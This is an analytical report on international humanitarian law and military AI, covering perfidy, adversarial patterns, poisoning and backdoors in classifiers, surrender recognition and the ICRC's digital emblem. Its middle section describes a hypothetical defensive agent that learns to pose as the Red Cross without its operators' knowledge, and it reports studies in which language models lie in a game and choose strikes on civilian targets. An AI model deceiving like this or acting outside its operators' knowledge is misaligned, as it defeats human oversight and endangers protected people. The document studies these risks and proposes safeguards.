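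Whether it could be perfidy depends on why the hackers chose the pattern. They are blending in if they chose it because it is common on that network, but exploiting the law if they chose it because the defenders leave aid organisations alone. In the second case, a resulting death could make the operation perfidy, at least if functional reliance is enough. Most hacking kills nobody, so the ban would rarely apply, but the practice could still do a lot of damage. Aid organisations send only a small share of the world's traffic, and when genuine signals are rare, as with white flags, a few fakes can destroy trust in them. Defenders who discovered the trick would probably start blocking the real organisation.

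### Birds, fish and robots in human form

Disguising a drone as a bird does not feign legal protection, because the law of war gives animals no special protection. Armies have long used horses, dogs and pigeons, and Henderson and colleagues find no rule against making an armed drone look like a flying animal. They are less sure whether such a drone needs markings. Custom requires military aircraft to show their nationality and military character, but a mark would be practically invisible on a drone like the Delfly Micro, which weighs three grams and has a ten-centimetre wingspan.

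Henderson and colleagues reason in much the same way about the GhostSwimmer, a robotic fish about five feet long that the U.S. Navy tested in 2014. An enemy who takes the machine for a fish and ignores it has misjudged a threat, not a legal status. They ask mainly whether its operators deliberately invited a belief about legal protection or only took advantage of poor observation. The answer should be the same if a classifier, rather than a person, mistakes the machine for a fish. If armies learn to distrust fish and birds, the harm will mainly be to those animals.

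No rule requires armies to mark their land vehicles, so they may use an unmarked robot mule. This reasoning does not extend to a robot shaped like a person, because a person who looks like a civilian is normally protected. Henderson and colleagues argue that the law should require a robot with a broadly human form to wear a uniform or another distinctive sign, because an unmarked one would endanger civilians.

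Existing law may already cover the worst case, in which a commander sends an unmarked robot towards a checkpoint, intending the soldiers there to take it for a civilian, and it kills them. Perfidy depends on what the commander led the soldiers to believe, even though a machine can never have civilian status. The soldiers held fire because they thought the law protected the figure walking towards them. If the checkpoint is automated and its classifier outputs "civilian", it is again disputed whether functional reliance is enough for perfidy.

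### When the weapon fires at civilians

A countermeasure can also make an enemy's weapon fire at the wrong target. In one of Kwik's examples, fighters hand out bags at a market, and a pattern on the bags makes the enemy's automatic gun turret shoot the villagers who carry them. The fighters cause the shooting, even though the turret belongs to the enemy.

It matters which side counts as the attacker because the attacker has stricter duties. It must check that its targets are lawful, take precautions and refrain if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. The other side must still take constant care to spare civilians, but it does not have to weigh the expected harm to them against its military gain. Normally the side that fires is the attacker, even if a trick made it miss. Kwik worries that each side might regard the other as the attacker, so that neither takes the precautions.

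Kwik starts from the *Oslo Manual* of 2020, a restatement of the law by experts. Under the Manual, a hacker is responsible if he directs a weapon at targets of his choice, or if he intends it to hit civilians or to strike indiscriminately. The Manual does not extend this responsibility to a hacker who merely foresees that the weapon will become indiscriminate. Boothby likewise exempts a "parry", which deflects an attack without taking over the weapon.

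Kwik would extend responsibility to reasonably foreseeable harm, so the side that uses a countermeasure would count as an attacker if it could foresee that deaths, injuries or damage would result, even if it did not want them. Kwik's reason is that people often can't see the patterns that fool a sensor, so even a careful owner may not notice the problem until the weapon has fired.

Foreseeability matters little when a side intends the harm. Making a drone fire on its owner's tanks is an attack, though it may be a lawful one, while the market bags example is an attack on civilians and possibly a war crime. The test matters most when a side doesn't care what the weapon hits. A pattern that makes a system detect tanks that aren't there may only waste ammunition if it is used in an open field. In a town, some of the shots will probably hit civilians, so the side using the pattern would have to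 weigh that harm first. A pattern that hides a tank usually makes the weapon fire less, so Kwik would not normally count its use as an attack.

Timing also matters. If an army tampers with the data on which the enemy trains its software, which engineers call poisoning, but the enemy will not use the software for another month, the army can hardly predict who will be near it. Kwik thinks the harm may then be too remote to make the tampering an attack. Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that produces a chosen error whenever it appears. In one experiment, a single added pixel made a classifier read any digit as an 8. Whoever holds the trigger decides when and where the error happens, and so can foresee its effects much better.

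Kwik's test has an awkward consequence for defenders. In the Second World War, British false reports led German forces to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. Kwik presumes the aim was to draw the bombs away from military targets. If the British could foresee where the bombs would land, the test would seem to make them attackers of those neighbourhoods. Boothby's "parry" more naturally describes a country deflecting an attack on itself. Still, it seems reasonable to expect a government that can influence where bombs fall to consider who lives there.

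Even if responsibility shifts, the weapon's owner must still test the system, monitor it and intervene when it goes wrong. Kwik limits this duty to countermeasures that the owner could foresee and identify. Given what Rando and colleagues report, an owner in 2026 can hardly claim that adversarial inputs in general were unforeseeable, but might claim that a particular pattern was. Proving what the other side foresaw will be even harder, because that side can remove the pattern afterwards. Kwik concedes this and presents the test mainly as guidance for commanders who want to know their duties before they act.

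## What if an AI agent comes up with the deception itself?

In the cases so far, a person chose the deception and software carried it out or was deceived by it. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction, might come up with a forbidden deception that nobody ordered. Jonathan Kwik and Adriaan Wiese, who runs the company Mercury Autonomous Systems, described how this could happen in a December 2025 article for the Lieber Institute. In their scenario, an agent that protects a military network finds that attackers back off when it poses as the ICRC, and starts doing so without its operators' knowledge. They base this on how such agents learn, and report no experiment or real incident.

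### How an agent could learn to pose as the Red Cross

Armies are short of people who can defend computer networks, and some attacks move too fast for people to respond to. Kwik and Wiese expect armies to give more of this work to cyber-defence agents, which detect intrusions and decide how to respond. They found no lawyer who had objected to purely defensive agents, presumably because guarding a network looks harmless.

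One way to build such an agent is reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions, receives a score, and gradually learns to repeat whatever raised it. Its designers choose the score but not the methods, so it can find methods they never thought of.

An obvious goal for a defensive agent is to minimize the number of successful attacks. By this measure, an attack that a firewall blocks is as good a result as one that the enemy calls off out of respect for the law.

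The agent also needs data that connect the ICRC with fewer attacks. Kwik and Wiese suggest that it might find this connection in past records or in one of the many web pages about the ICRC's protected status. The records might not show fewer attacks, however. In January 2022, the ICRC discovered that hackers had broken into servers that held its data on more than 515,000 people. Kwik and Wiese acknowledge that the trick would only work on attackers who obey the law.

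An agent that learns purely by trial and error in a simulator gains nothing from displaying a false red cross unless the simulated attackers spare the ICRC, so it would be more likely to learn the deception from real attacks. An agent that uses a language model could come up with it without trial and error, because the model's training text almost certainly covers the ICRC and its protection.

Finally, the agent must be able to carry out the deception, and network defenders already use similar tools. A honeypot is a fake system that draws intruders away from the real one. Software that can make a fake server look like another organisation's can also make it look like the ICRC's. A honeypot attracts attacks, like a dummy tank, while a false ICRC site discourages them, like a false white flag, but the agent can build both with the same tools. *Can AI independently decide to commit wartime treachery?*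 (2025), in which Kwik's employer, the Asser Institute, summarises the article, adds that the agent could do this before a human operator notices.

Kwik and Wiese compare the agent with the people who made the law of war, who knew that false protective signals work but banned them to preserve long-term trust. An agent might use such signals because they work, without considering the loss of trust. Programming it to value the future more would not fully solve the problem, because much of the later harm falls on others. If attackers learn that ICRC sites may be fake, they may attack real ones, and those attacks do not lower the agent's score.

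### Penalties and forbidden actions

Suppose that a network faces 100 attacks a month. Ordinary decoys cut that to 60, and a false Red Cross identity cuts it to 20. An agent that considers only the number of attacks will choose the false identity.

The army could add a penalty to the agent's score whenever it catches the agent doing this. Let *q* be the chance of catching it and *F* the penalty, measured in attacks. The false identity then costs 20 + *qF* on average, and ordinary decoys still cost 60. The penalty works only if 20 + *qF* is more than 60, which means that

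*qF* > 40.

If the army catches one false identity in four, the penalty must exceed 160. Even a penalty of 100, equal to a month of undefended attacks, adds only 25 on average. The false identity would then average 45, which is still better than 60. If the army catches only one in twenty, the penalty must exceed 800.

The required penalty also depends on how carefully the enemy respects the emblem. If the enemy is so careful that the false identity cuts attacks to 5, *qF* must exceed 55, so at 25% detection the penalty must exceed 220. The incentive to cheat is therefore strongest against the enemy that best respects the emblem, as in the compliance paradox that White, Kwik and Velenczei describe.

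An enormous penalty can also discourage lawful decoys if the army's checks sometimes flag them by mistake. Suppose this happens 1% of the time and the penalty is 10,000. With lawful decoys, the agent's total would be 60 plus an average of 100 in mistaken penalties, or 160. That is worse than the 100 attacks the network would suffer with no decoys, so the agent would stop using them. In this example, the penalty has to be between about 167 and 4,000 to prevent the false identity without also discouraging lawful decoys. An army that did not know its own error rates could easily set the penalty outside that range.

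These calculations are unnecessary if a filter outside the agent rejects any decoy that imitates the ICRC. The possible gain then no longer matters, and nobody has to catch the agent afterwards. Kwik and Wiese propose training the agent further on examples chosen by people, so that it learns which domains, signs and internet addresses it may not imitate. This is slightly weaker, because training only makes the forbidden action less likely, whereas a filter can block it. They also warn that such training is technically difficult because the agent faces so many possible actions and situations.

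A filter blocks only the identities on its list. Suppose the list covers the ICRC but not a small medical charity, and posing as the charity cuts attacks to 30. The agent will then pose as the charity, because 30 attacks is still better than 60. The army could instead list the identities that the agent may use, such as invented companies and the army's own dummy servers. That would give up some of the inventiveness that makes these agents attractive. But in the example, the army would lose only protection against 40 attacks, and it had no right to gain that protection in this way.

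### Do AI models deceive opponents or break the law of war in tests?

Two studies from 2025 tested related behaviour. Neither put an agent in the position that Kwik and Wiese describe.

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) adapted a party game in which players belong to secret factions. They gave each language model an invented record of the game up to the sixth round and assigned it the role of the hidden leader. The other players then demanded to know its faction. The game had a rule against lying, but an incoming president could pardon offenders, so nobody enforced it. A model that told the truth would probably lose. All 38 models lied at least once, as did all six models tested on a version with snails and slugs instead of political parties.

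Even a model that rarely lies can easily do so at least once. Each model had between 2 and 30 trials, and one that lied only a tenth of the time would have a 96% chance of lying at least once in 30 trials. Lying is also the obvious way to win the game, and players of such games expect it. A lie about one's faction is more like a ruse than like a false claim to protection. The most relevant finding is that an unenforced rule did not reliably prevent lying, even though the models were given the rule.

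The other study, *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), tested the choice of targets in 90 simulated conflicts, 30 for each of three models. In each run, the same model played six fictional nations for 14 turns, and each nation chose up to three actions per turn from a fixed list of 30. Five actions were strikes on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. Llama 3.1 chose at least one such strike in about two-thirds of its runs, GPT-4o in about one-third and Gemini 2.5 in about one-sixth.

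Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 of these strikes per run and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. Each run allowed at most 252 choices, so the strikes were a small share of what the models did. But a real army would not excuse an attack on a hospital just because its other decisions were lawful. The models also struck "dual-use" targets, such as railway stations and power plants, about 15 to 17 times per run. Those strikes can be lawful, depending on the target's military value and the expected harm to civilians.

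Drinkall contrasts this method with earlier work by Mavi and colleagues, who gave models unlawful orders and checked whether they refused. A model might refuse an explicit order to bomb a hospital but still choose that strike from a menu of options. The menu is therefore the more relevant test for an agent that has a goal but no detailed orders. However, the menu listed the unlawful option, so the models did not have to think of it themselves. All three models are also well out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

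Researchers could test Kwik and Wiese's scenario directly and fairly easily. They could put an agent in charge of a simulated network, program the attackers to spare medical and humanitarian systems, and count how often the agent starts to imitate one. They could then repeat the test with attackers that don't spare these systems. If the imitation disappeared, that would suggest the agent had been exploiting the attackers' restraint and not just making its servers harder to recognise.

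### How the law treats a deception that nobody planned

Kwik and Wiese conclude that operators' ignorance makes no difference to whether their side has misused the emblem. They cite Bothe and colleagues' commentary on the Protocols, which states that improper use breaches Article 38 "whether or not deception was consummated". But that phrase is about whether the trick succeeded, not whether anyone intended it.

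The wording of Article 38 supports their conclusion better. It bans any improper use of the red cross, but only deliberate misuse of signs such as the emblem for cultural property. The drafters presumably had a reason for including "deliberately" in only one of the two sentences. By the same reasoning, if an agent marks a server with the emblem for cultural property, its army might not be in breach until somebody discovers the emblem and leaves it there.

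A fake website that displays a red cross is the clearest violation. Kwik and Wiese expect that lawyers would have to judge each technique separately for imitations that show no emblem, such as the false ICRC email address on which the Tallinn experts disagreed.

At the International Criminal Court, misuse of the emblem is a crime only if it leads to death or serious injury. A website that merely makes hackers go away causes neither, so the Asser Institute goes too far in calling the scenario an "accidental" war crime.

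Perfidy is harder to establish because it requires both intent and a death, injury or capture, which a purely defensive agent will rarely cause. But the network it defends may also control weapons. Suppose hackers are about to disable a server that directs armed drones. They see what looks like an ICRC page and stop, and that night the drones kill ten soldiers on the hackers' side. The hackers held back because of a false claim to protection, and people died as a result, but nobody planned a betrayal. White, Kwik and Velenczei's definition of AI-to-AI perfidy would not cover this case either.

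A deception may count as unplanned only until someone on the deceiving side notices it. If the operators find the false page the next morning and keep it because it works, they now intend the deception, and later deaths could make it perfidy.

The agent might instead pose as an ordinary civilian network. Kwik and Wiese think this is permissible if it is purely defensive, since the law prohibits feigning civilian status mainly when it leads to killing, injury or capture. "Permissible" may be too strong, because a false claim to civilian status that harms nobody falls into the grey area that Onishi describes.

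Whether the agent may lawfully imitate the enemy's own network depends on how one reads the ban on using enemy insignia. Some lawyers apply the ban only to attacks. A broader reading also covers using the insignia to shield military operations, which is the agent's purpose.

### Who could answer for it?

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by government experts who met under a UN-backed weapons treaty, holds that states and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about autonomous weapons and cannot shift the blame to the machine. It does not settle which individual is responsible, or how much that person must have known.

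The state is the easiest to hold responsible. Under Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything the members of its armed forces do, including deploying the agent. Since misuse of the red cross requires no intent, the state can be in breach even if every individual behaved reasonably. It would have to end the misuse and might owe compensation. The state would be responsible for perfidy only if someone acting for it intended the betrayal.

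Punishing an individual normally requires some personal fault. The table applies three possible standards to a commander who deployed the agent.

| What the commander knew before deploying the agent | Intent | Recklessness | Foreseeability |
|---|---|---|---|
| In tests, the agent always posed as the ICRC | Met | Met | Met |
| Testers warned that it might, and the commander took the risk | Not met | Met | Met |
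| Nobody warned the commander, but a competent officer would have asked | Not met | Not met | Met |
| No competent officer could have predicted it | Not met | Not met | Not met |

The Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge. A person intends a result if they mean to cause it or know that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. Judges at the International Criminal Court have mostly taken this to exclude recklessness, which is seeing a serious risk and taking it anyway. The ICRC's commentary on Additional Protocol I, however, counts recklessness as "wilful" conduct, which the Protocol requires for grave breaches. But misuse of an emblem is a grave breach only if it is perfidious, so the prosecutor would still have to show an intent to betray.

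Foreseeability depends only on what a reasonable person would have predicted. In a 2024 article, Kwik used this test to decide when tampering with an enemy's weapon counts as an attack. Foreseeability is a sensible basis for duties to test and supervise, but it would be a harsh one for a war crimes conviction. An officer who failed to imagine a strange result of machine learning has done something much less serious than one who raised a false white flag. But not having imagined it is a weaker excuse now that Kwik and Wiese have published the scenario.

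An operator watching the agent may have only seconds to react, so it would be unfair to blame him for the first false page. He is more open to blame if he sees the page and does nothing.

A commander can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates, including crimes he didn't know about but should have. But this liability requires a subordinate who committed a crime. If the agent came up with the deception itself, there may be no such person, and a prosecutor would have to rely on the commander's own decision to deploy the agent or leave it running.

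The developer probably had the best chance to prevent the deception, because it chose what to reward the agent for. But developers are often civilians who finished their work years before the war. The Rome Statute punishes those who assist a crime only if they act for the purpose of facilitating it, and a careless engineer has no such purpose. The company is more likely to face consequences under contracts, military procurement rules and national liability law than in a war crimes court.

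### Legal reviews of new weapons

It is better to find the problem before deployment. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state carries out this review itself and need not publish the result. The United States, which is not bound by Article 36, reviews its weapons under its own policy.

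The phrase "means or method of warfare" covers more than weapons, and systematically deceiving enemy hackers could count as a method. A state might still decide that a cyber-defence agent needs no review because it is not a weapon, or never consider a review because it thinks of the agent as security software.

Even a careful review could miss the deception if the simulated attackers treat every server alike, because the agent would gain nothing by posing as the ICRC and might never do it. The reviewers would need to include simulated attackers who obey the law of war, which security testers normally have little reason to do.

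Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. Suppose the agent would pose as the ICRC in one attack out of 100. Reviewers who simulate 100 attacks have a 37% chance of never seeing it. With 300 simulated attacks, the chance falls to about 5%. If the agent does this only against one kind of attacker, these figures apply only to tests with that kind of attacker.

An agent that keeps learning can also change after the review. The GGE on LAWS draft recommends a new review when a modification significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or its expected effects. This works less well for an agent that changes a little with every attack than for a distinct software update, because none of the small changes seems significant enough on its own to warrant a new review.

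The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* likewise warns that users may be unable to predict or explain what autonomous weapons do if the weapons continue to change after activation. It calls for a treaty to ban weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. It also argues that commanders must assess in advance every strike that an autonomous weapon might make. One could similarly require commanders to know in advance every identity that an agent might assume to deceive an enemy. A list of approved decoys would make that feasible.

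### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 member states act by consensus, so any one can block a decision. The expert group that wrote the draft met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026.

Its December 2025 draft would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL and require "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over the others. It does not mention perfidy or emblems, but its general requirement to obey IHL covers both.

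Two features of the draft limit its relevance to learned deception. First, the draft applies only to weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. An armed convoy that had learned to send medical codes could be covered, but an agent that only puts up false websites would not. Second, the draft asks states to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters, including through machine learning in real time. An agent that had learned during training to fake a red cross would not need to change them once deployed.

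The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. At a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, the group's chair called the agreement a "monumental result". Austria's delegate complained that the group had deleted important paragraphs and that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for additional restrictions. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report understated the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

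The wording on legal reviews seems to have become firmer since the December draft, which said that states "should" conduct them. On the group's last day, according to a United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate listed the paragraph on reviews among those that used "must". Turkey, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, added that it understood "must" to refer only to obligations that each state already had. On that reading, the change gives states outside the Protocol no new duty to conduct reviews.

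The member states met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do next. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiating rules (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, which the United States, Russia and Israel opposed (Farge, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, Reuters, 2026). The conference agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 but left open whether it would be legally binding.

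*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the text weakened during the last night. At about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but news agencies reported the same outcome.

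Some observers and former military officials told Farge that states should be ready to consider talks outside the present framework, so that a single government could not block a text. Russia had already called that counterproductive. A treaty written without Russia, the United States and Israel might contain stricter rules, including on agents that learn after deployment, but it would not bind three of the countries most likely to use such agents.

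## How can a machine tell a genuine claim of protection from a false one?

A ban on false protective signals does little to protect a surrendering soldier if the weapon facing him cannot recognise a real one. The weapon's software would have to interpret his gestures from camera images. A hospital's computer network can instead publish a digitally signed message that other software can check.

### What counts as surrender

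The treaties forbid attacks on people who surrender but barely explain how to do it. Buchan (2018), in *The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law*, draws on military manuals and past wars to propose a test with three questions:

- Has the person done something that clearly shows an intention to stop fighting?
- Is it reasonable, in the circumstances, to expect the opposing force to notice?
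- Has the person submitted unconditionally to the captor's authority?

People who want to surrender must make that intention clear. Armies widely accept laying down one's weapons and raising one's hands as a sign of surrender. Retreating is not enough, because retreating troops may regroup and counterattack. An army has no general duty to invite the enemy to surrender before attacking, though it must give people who parachute from a stricken aircraft a reasonable chance to surrender once they land.

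A white flag is an uncertain sign of surrender. French, Belgian and Cameroonian manuals treat it as surrender, but the United States says it signals only a wish to negotiate, and the British manual gives it both meanings. At Goose Green in the Falklands War of 1982, some Argentine soldiers raised a white flag. When a British lieutenant and two soldiers went forward to accept the surrender, Argentine fire killed them, possibly because other Argentines did not know about the flag. Engineers who train software to recognise surrender must decide what a white flag means before they label their pictures, and engineers in different countries might label the same picture differently.

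Under the second question, attackers are protected if they could not have known about a surrender. In the Gulf War of 1991, American tanks fitted with ploughs filled in Iraqi trenches and buried soldiers who had tried to surrender. An official American report said that a soldier who fights until the last possible moment takes the risk that his enemy will not see him give up, or cannot stop in time. But Buchan thinks a commander who has the enemy pinned down may have to check for surrenders with whatever equipment is at hand, such as night-vision goggles. By the same reasoning, the law may require more checking by a drone that has a good camera and time to look.

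The third question still matters after a soldier raises his hands to surrender. If he refuses a reasonable order to lie down or keep still, he loses his protection, though a captor may not order him into danger. A machine that accepts surrenders on its own would therefore need a way to give orders and judge whether people were obeying them.

People on the ground can surrender to an aircraft if they make their intention clear enough. During the Iraq War, the crew of an Apache helicopter reported that two insurgents had come out of a truck wanting to surrender. An American military lawyer, who thought that nobody could surrender to an aircraft, advised that they were still valid targets, and the crew killed them. Buchan agrees with another scholar, Roberts, that this advice was "dogmatic and wrong".

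### Surrendering to drones in Ukraine

Many such surrenders have since taken place in the war in Ukraine. In late 2022, the Ukrainian military published instructions for Russian soldiers who wanted to surrender to a drone. A soldier was to contact a hotline, meet the drone at an agreed place and follow it to Ukrainian troops.

Other soldiers have surrendered to drones without arranging it in advance. In May 2023, a Russian soldier in a trench near Bakhmut gestured to the drones attacking him that he wanted to give up. The operators dropped a note telling him to follow, and a drone led him across the battlefield to the Ukrainian lines. In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade announced that it had taken prisoners in the Kharkiv region without using infantry in the assault. Flying drones and ground robots carrying explosives had attacked a Russian position. When another robot approached,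 the soldiers inside held up a sign saying they wanted to surrender, and drones guided them out.

In these cases, people watching through the cameras decided to hold fire. These incidents show that a soldier can surrender to a distant operator through a machine, but not that software can recognise a surrender by itself. They also show that a surrender can depend heavily on improvised signals. No manual lists a handwritten sign or a note dropped from a drone as standard, but both sides understood them.

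The walk to captivity can be dangerous because it may cross mined ground or expose the soldier to fire from his own army. A soldier who hesitates to follow a drone may be afraid of shells rather than resisting capture. An operator or a program would have to distinguish fear from resistance, and Buchan's limit on what a captor may demand would matter in such cases.

### Can software recognise a surrender?

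Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, predicted that robots would struggle to recognise surrender for years, perhaps decades. A robot may easily pick out a tank, but it also has to see, perhaps through smoke, that a soldier has dropped his rifle, left cover and raised his hands. It has to understand the context too, because the signs of surrender vary between countries and types of unit. A tank crew typically turns the turret backwards, opens the hatches and climbs out, while a submarine may surface and fly a white flag. Sparrow concluded that recognising surrender means recognising an intention, which people do far better than machines.

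The argument from perception is weaker than it was in 2015 because computer vision has improved so much. Some AI models can now describe what the people in a picture are doing, and could probably read the sign that the soldiers in Kharkiv held up.

Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, disputes the argument that recognising surrender requires reading a person's intentions. Article 41 protects someone who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, so the enemy only has to recognise the expression. The recognised gestures, such as putting down a rifle, also tend to disarm the person making them. Wood says that machines can reliably detect such patterns and that some autonomous platforms already do.

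Wood is right about the law, and Buchan's first question supports the same conclusion. The claim about reliability is harder to judge without knowing how often, in battlefield conditions, these systems miss a real surrender or report one when nobody is surrendering.

Sparrow's argument about deception has held up better. Soldiers facing a robot that spares everyone with raised hands could raise theirs whenever it appeared and pick up their rifles when it left. If they started shooting while it was still there, the robot could record that their surrender was false, but it would have to decide what to do if the same unit surrendered again, perhaps sincerely. Sparrow thinks the robot would be justified in attacking only if it could be very confident that both surrenders were false.

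Robots also cannot easily take prisoners. According to Sparrow, soldiers who surrender to a robot when no troops are near enough to collect them may take up arms again after a reasonable time. Their enemies might then see every surrender to a robot as a trick, even if most were sincere. The Ukrainian practice of leading people to waiting troops avoids this problem near the front line, but a weapon operating far beyond it has no troops to lead them to.

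The wounded are even harder to identify, because an unconscious soldier gives no signal. Article 41 protects anyone who "should be recognized" as *hors de combat*, and Wood argues that this depends on the information an attacker can reasonably obtain. An infantryman clearing a trench can see and hear things that a helicopter crew cannot, so he must meet a higher standard. This is a good answer to the claim that every autonomous weapon that cannot recognise the wounded breaks the law. But the argument is stronger for a missile than for an armed robot inside the trench, because the robot is in the infantryman's position.

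Sparrow describes three standards that a machine might have to meet: performing as well as soldiers actually do, as well as they would if they made every reasonable effort, or almost perfectly. Someone who cares only about reducing deaths should accept the lowest standard, since replacing soldiers with slightly better machines would save lives, but anyone who thinks each surrendering person has a right to be spared will want a higher one. Sparrow did not choose between the standards, but doubted that robots would soon meet even the lowest.

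The need for recognition also depends on how long the weapon operates by itself. If a weapon hits its target seconds after launch, the person who launched it can check for surrender beforehand, and the target has little time to surrender afterwards. A drone that circles for hours may encounter people whose intentions have changed since launch.

### When half the flags are wrong

Even a fairly accurate system makes many mistakes when surrenders are rare. As an invented example, suppose a system observes 1,000 enemy soldiers, of whom 20 are surrendering. It recognises 95% of the surrenders and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. It would then flag 19 soldiers correctly and about 20 wrongly, so about half of its flags would be mistakes.

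The system correctly flags 19 of the 20, but it also flags about 20 of the other 980, so about half its flags are wrong. Nobody has committed perfidy, and the soldiers the system misread may have been stretching, lifting a crate or waving to a friend.

The share of correct flags depends heavily on how common surrender is:

| Soldiers surrendering, out of 1,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
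|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 2 | about 20 | 9% |
| 20 | 19 | about 20 | 49% |
| 200 | 190 | 16 | 92% |

An army that tested its system on a mass surrender would think the system excellent, but on a quiet part of the front the system would make about ten errors for every surrender it found.

In the white-flag model, a soldier with much to lose needed a 90% chance that a surrender was real before accepting it. If 20 in 1,000 cases are surrenders, only about half of the cases this system flags are real. An observer who never misread a signal would face about the same odds if one soldier faked surrender for every one who surrendered genuinely.

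The comparison is a little too strict. A soldier lifting a crate is not luring anyone into an ambush, so sparing him by mistake usually does less harm than trusting someone who is faking surrender. And if holding fire risks only a robot, the army can spare people on weaker evidence. If the harm of losing the robot equals the benefit of accepting a genuine surrender, the required chance drops to 50%, which the system just misses. If the harm is half the benefit, the required chance is one in three, which the system easily exceeds. But if the robot is guarding a platoon, the possible losses again include the soldiers' lives.

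A commander whose weapons keep pausing for people carrying crates will be tempted to ignore the flags or ask for a stricter setting. If the stricter setting wrongly flags only 0.1% of people but recognises only 70% of surrenders, it produces 14 correct flags and about one wrong one. The system seems much better because 93% of its flags are correct, but it misses six surrendering soldiers instead of one. The commander sees every unnecessary pause, but a missed surrender may look like any other enemy death. Ignoring the flags altogether would leave all 20 exposed, and deliberately ordering this would come close to ordering that there be no survivors, which Article 40 of Additional Protocol I forbids.

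Human review solves only part of the problem. An operator could check the 39 or so soldiers the system flagged and dismiss the false alarms. But as Sparrow notes, a robot that requires human approval only in some cases can still attack someone it has wrongly classified as not surrendering. To find the one surrender the system missed, the operator would also have to check the roughly 961 soldiers it did not flag. Requiring approval for every attack would ensure this, but the weapons would lose the speed and independence from radio links that armies want from them.

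A second automatic check could help more if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, but two programs looking through the same smoke will often make the same mistake. If the mistakes were unrelated and the error rates were the same, the two checks together would wrongly flag less than one soldier in the example, but would miss about two surrenders instead of one.

Fake surrenders would make the system's flags less reliable, whether soldiers pretend to surrender or use adversarial inputs to trigger the label "surrendering". If ten of the 1,000 soldiers were faking and the system flagged them at the same rate as those genuinely surrendering, the share of flags that were correct would fall from 49% to about 40%.

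### Surrender beacons

Another approach is to change the weapon's task or the signal instead of improving the recogniser. John Canning suggested that autonomous weapons might attack only uncrewed systems, forces that are firing, or the enemy's weapons rather than the people holding them. Sparrow replies that soldiers would soon learn to stop shooting when a robot came near, which is lawful, and that disabling a gun can kill its crew. He prefers to confine such weapons to settings where surrender is easy to recognise, as with ships and armoured vehicles, or rare, as in combat between aircraft.

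He also considers giving military units a radio beacon that broadcasts surrender on an agreed frequency. Aircraft, ships and tanks could carry one, but it is hard to imagine every infantryman in the world doing so, let alone every insurgent. Robots would also still have to recognise gestures unless armies agreed that a beacon was the only way to surrender to one. Under that rule, a soldier whose beacon was lost or broken could not surrender. Machine-readable signals are more practical for hospitals' servers, which are already online and have staff to maintain them.

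### How the digital emblem works

Someone hacking a hospital's computers cannot see the red cross on its roof, and anyone can copy a picture of a red cross onto a website. The digital emblem is a proposed machine-readable, authenticated counterpart of the red cross, red crescent and red crystal for computers and networks. The ICRC has worked on the idea since 2020 and, according to its project page, *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*, chose a design called the Authentic Digital Emblem (ADEM) after nearly four years of consultations.

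ADEM relies on digital signatures. An organisation keeps one key secret and publishes a matching one. It signs a message with the secret key, and anyone can use the public key to check who signed the message and whether somebody has altered it since. Linker (2026), in *ADEM Core Specification*, describes the system in detail. For a hospital, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The hospital issues an emblem, a short signed file that lists the domain names or internet addresses it wants to mark and gives an expiry date.
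2. An authority, such as a government or a non-governmental organisation, signs an endorsement. This confirms that the key belongs to the hospital and that the hospital may issue emblems. It can also restrict the emblems to certain addresses or limit how long they last.
3. The hospital publishes the emblem and endorsements in the domain name system (DNS), the directory that computers use to turn names into addresses.
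4. A visitor, such as a military hacker planning to attack a server, looks up the server's name and downloads these records.
5. The visitor's software checks the signatures and expiry dates, confirms that the emblem covers this server, and looks for an endorsement from an authority that the visitor trusts.

The check has eight possible results, ranging from an unsigned emblem to one endorsed by a trusted authority. In an emergency, a hospital can issue a signed emblem without endorsement. Linker strongly advises visitors not to accept such an emblem until they have confirmed in some other way that the key is genuine.

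The design does not specify whose endorsements to trust. An army might accept keys from its own government and its allies, but most of the hospitals it could attack belong to the enemy, and the enemy's government will usually have endorsed them. Several authorities can endorse the same hospital, so a signature from a neutral state might help. The ICRC does not want a central body to decide whom to trust. Two of its advisers, D'Cunha and Vignati, say that each side's own authorities would control the use of the digital emblem, as they do with the painted one.

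ADEM would make some of the lies in earlier examples much harder to carry out. A cyber-defence agent that put up a false ICRC page could not produce the ICRC's signature, so an attacker who knew that real ICRC servers carried signed emblems could spot the fake.

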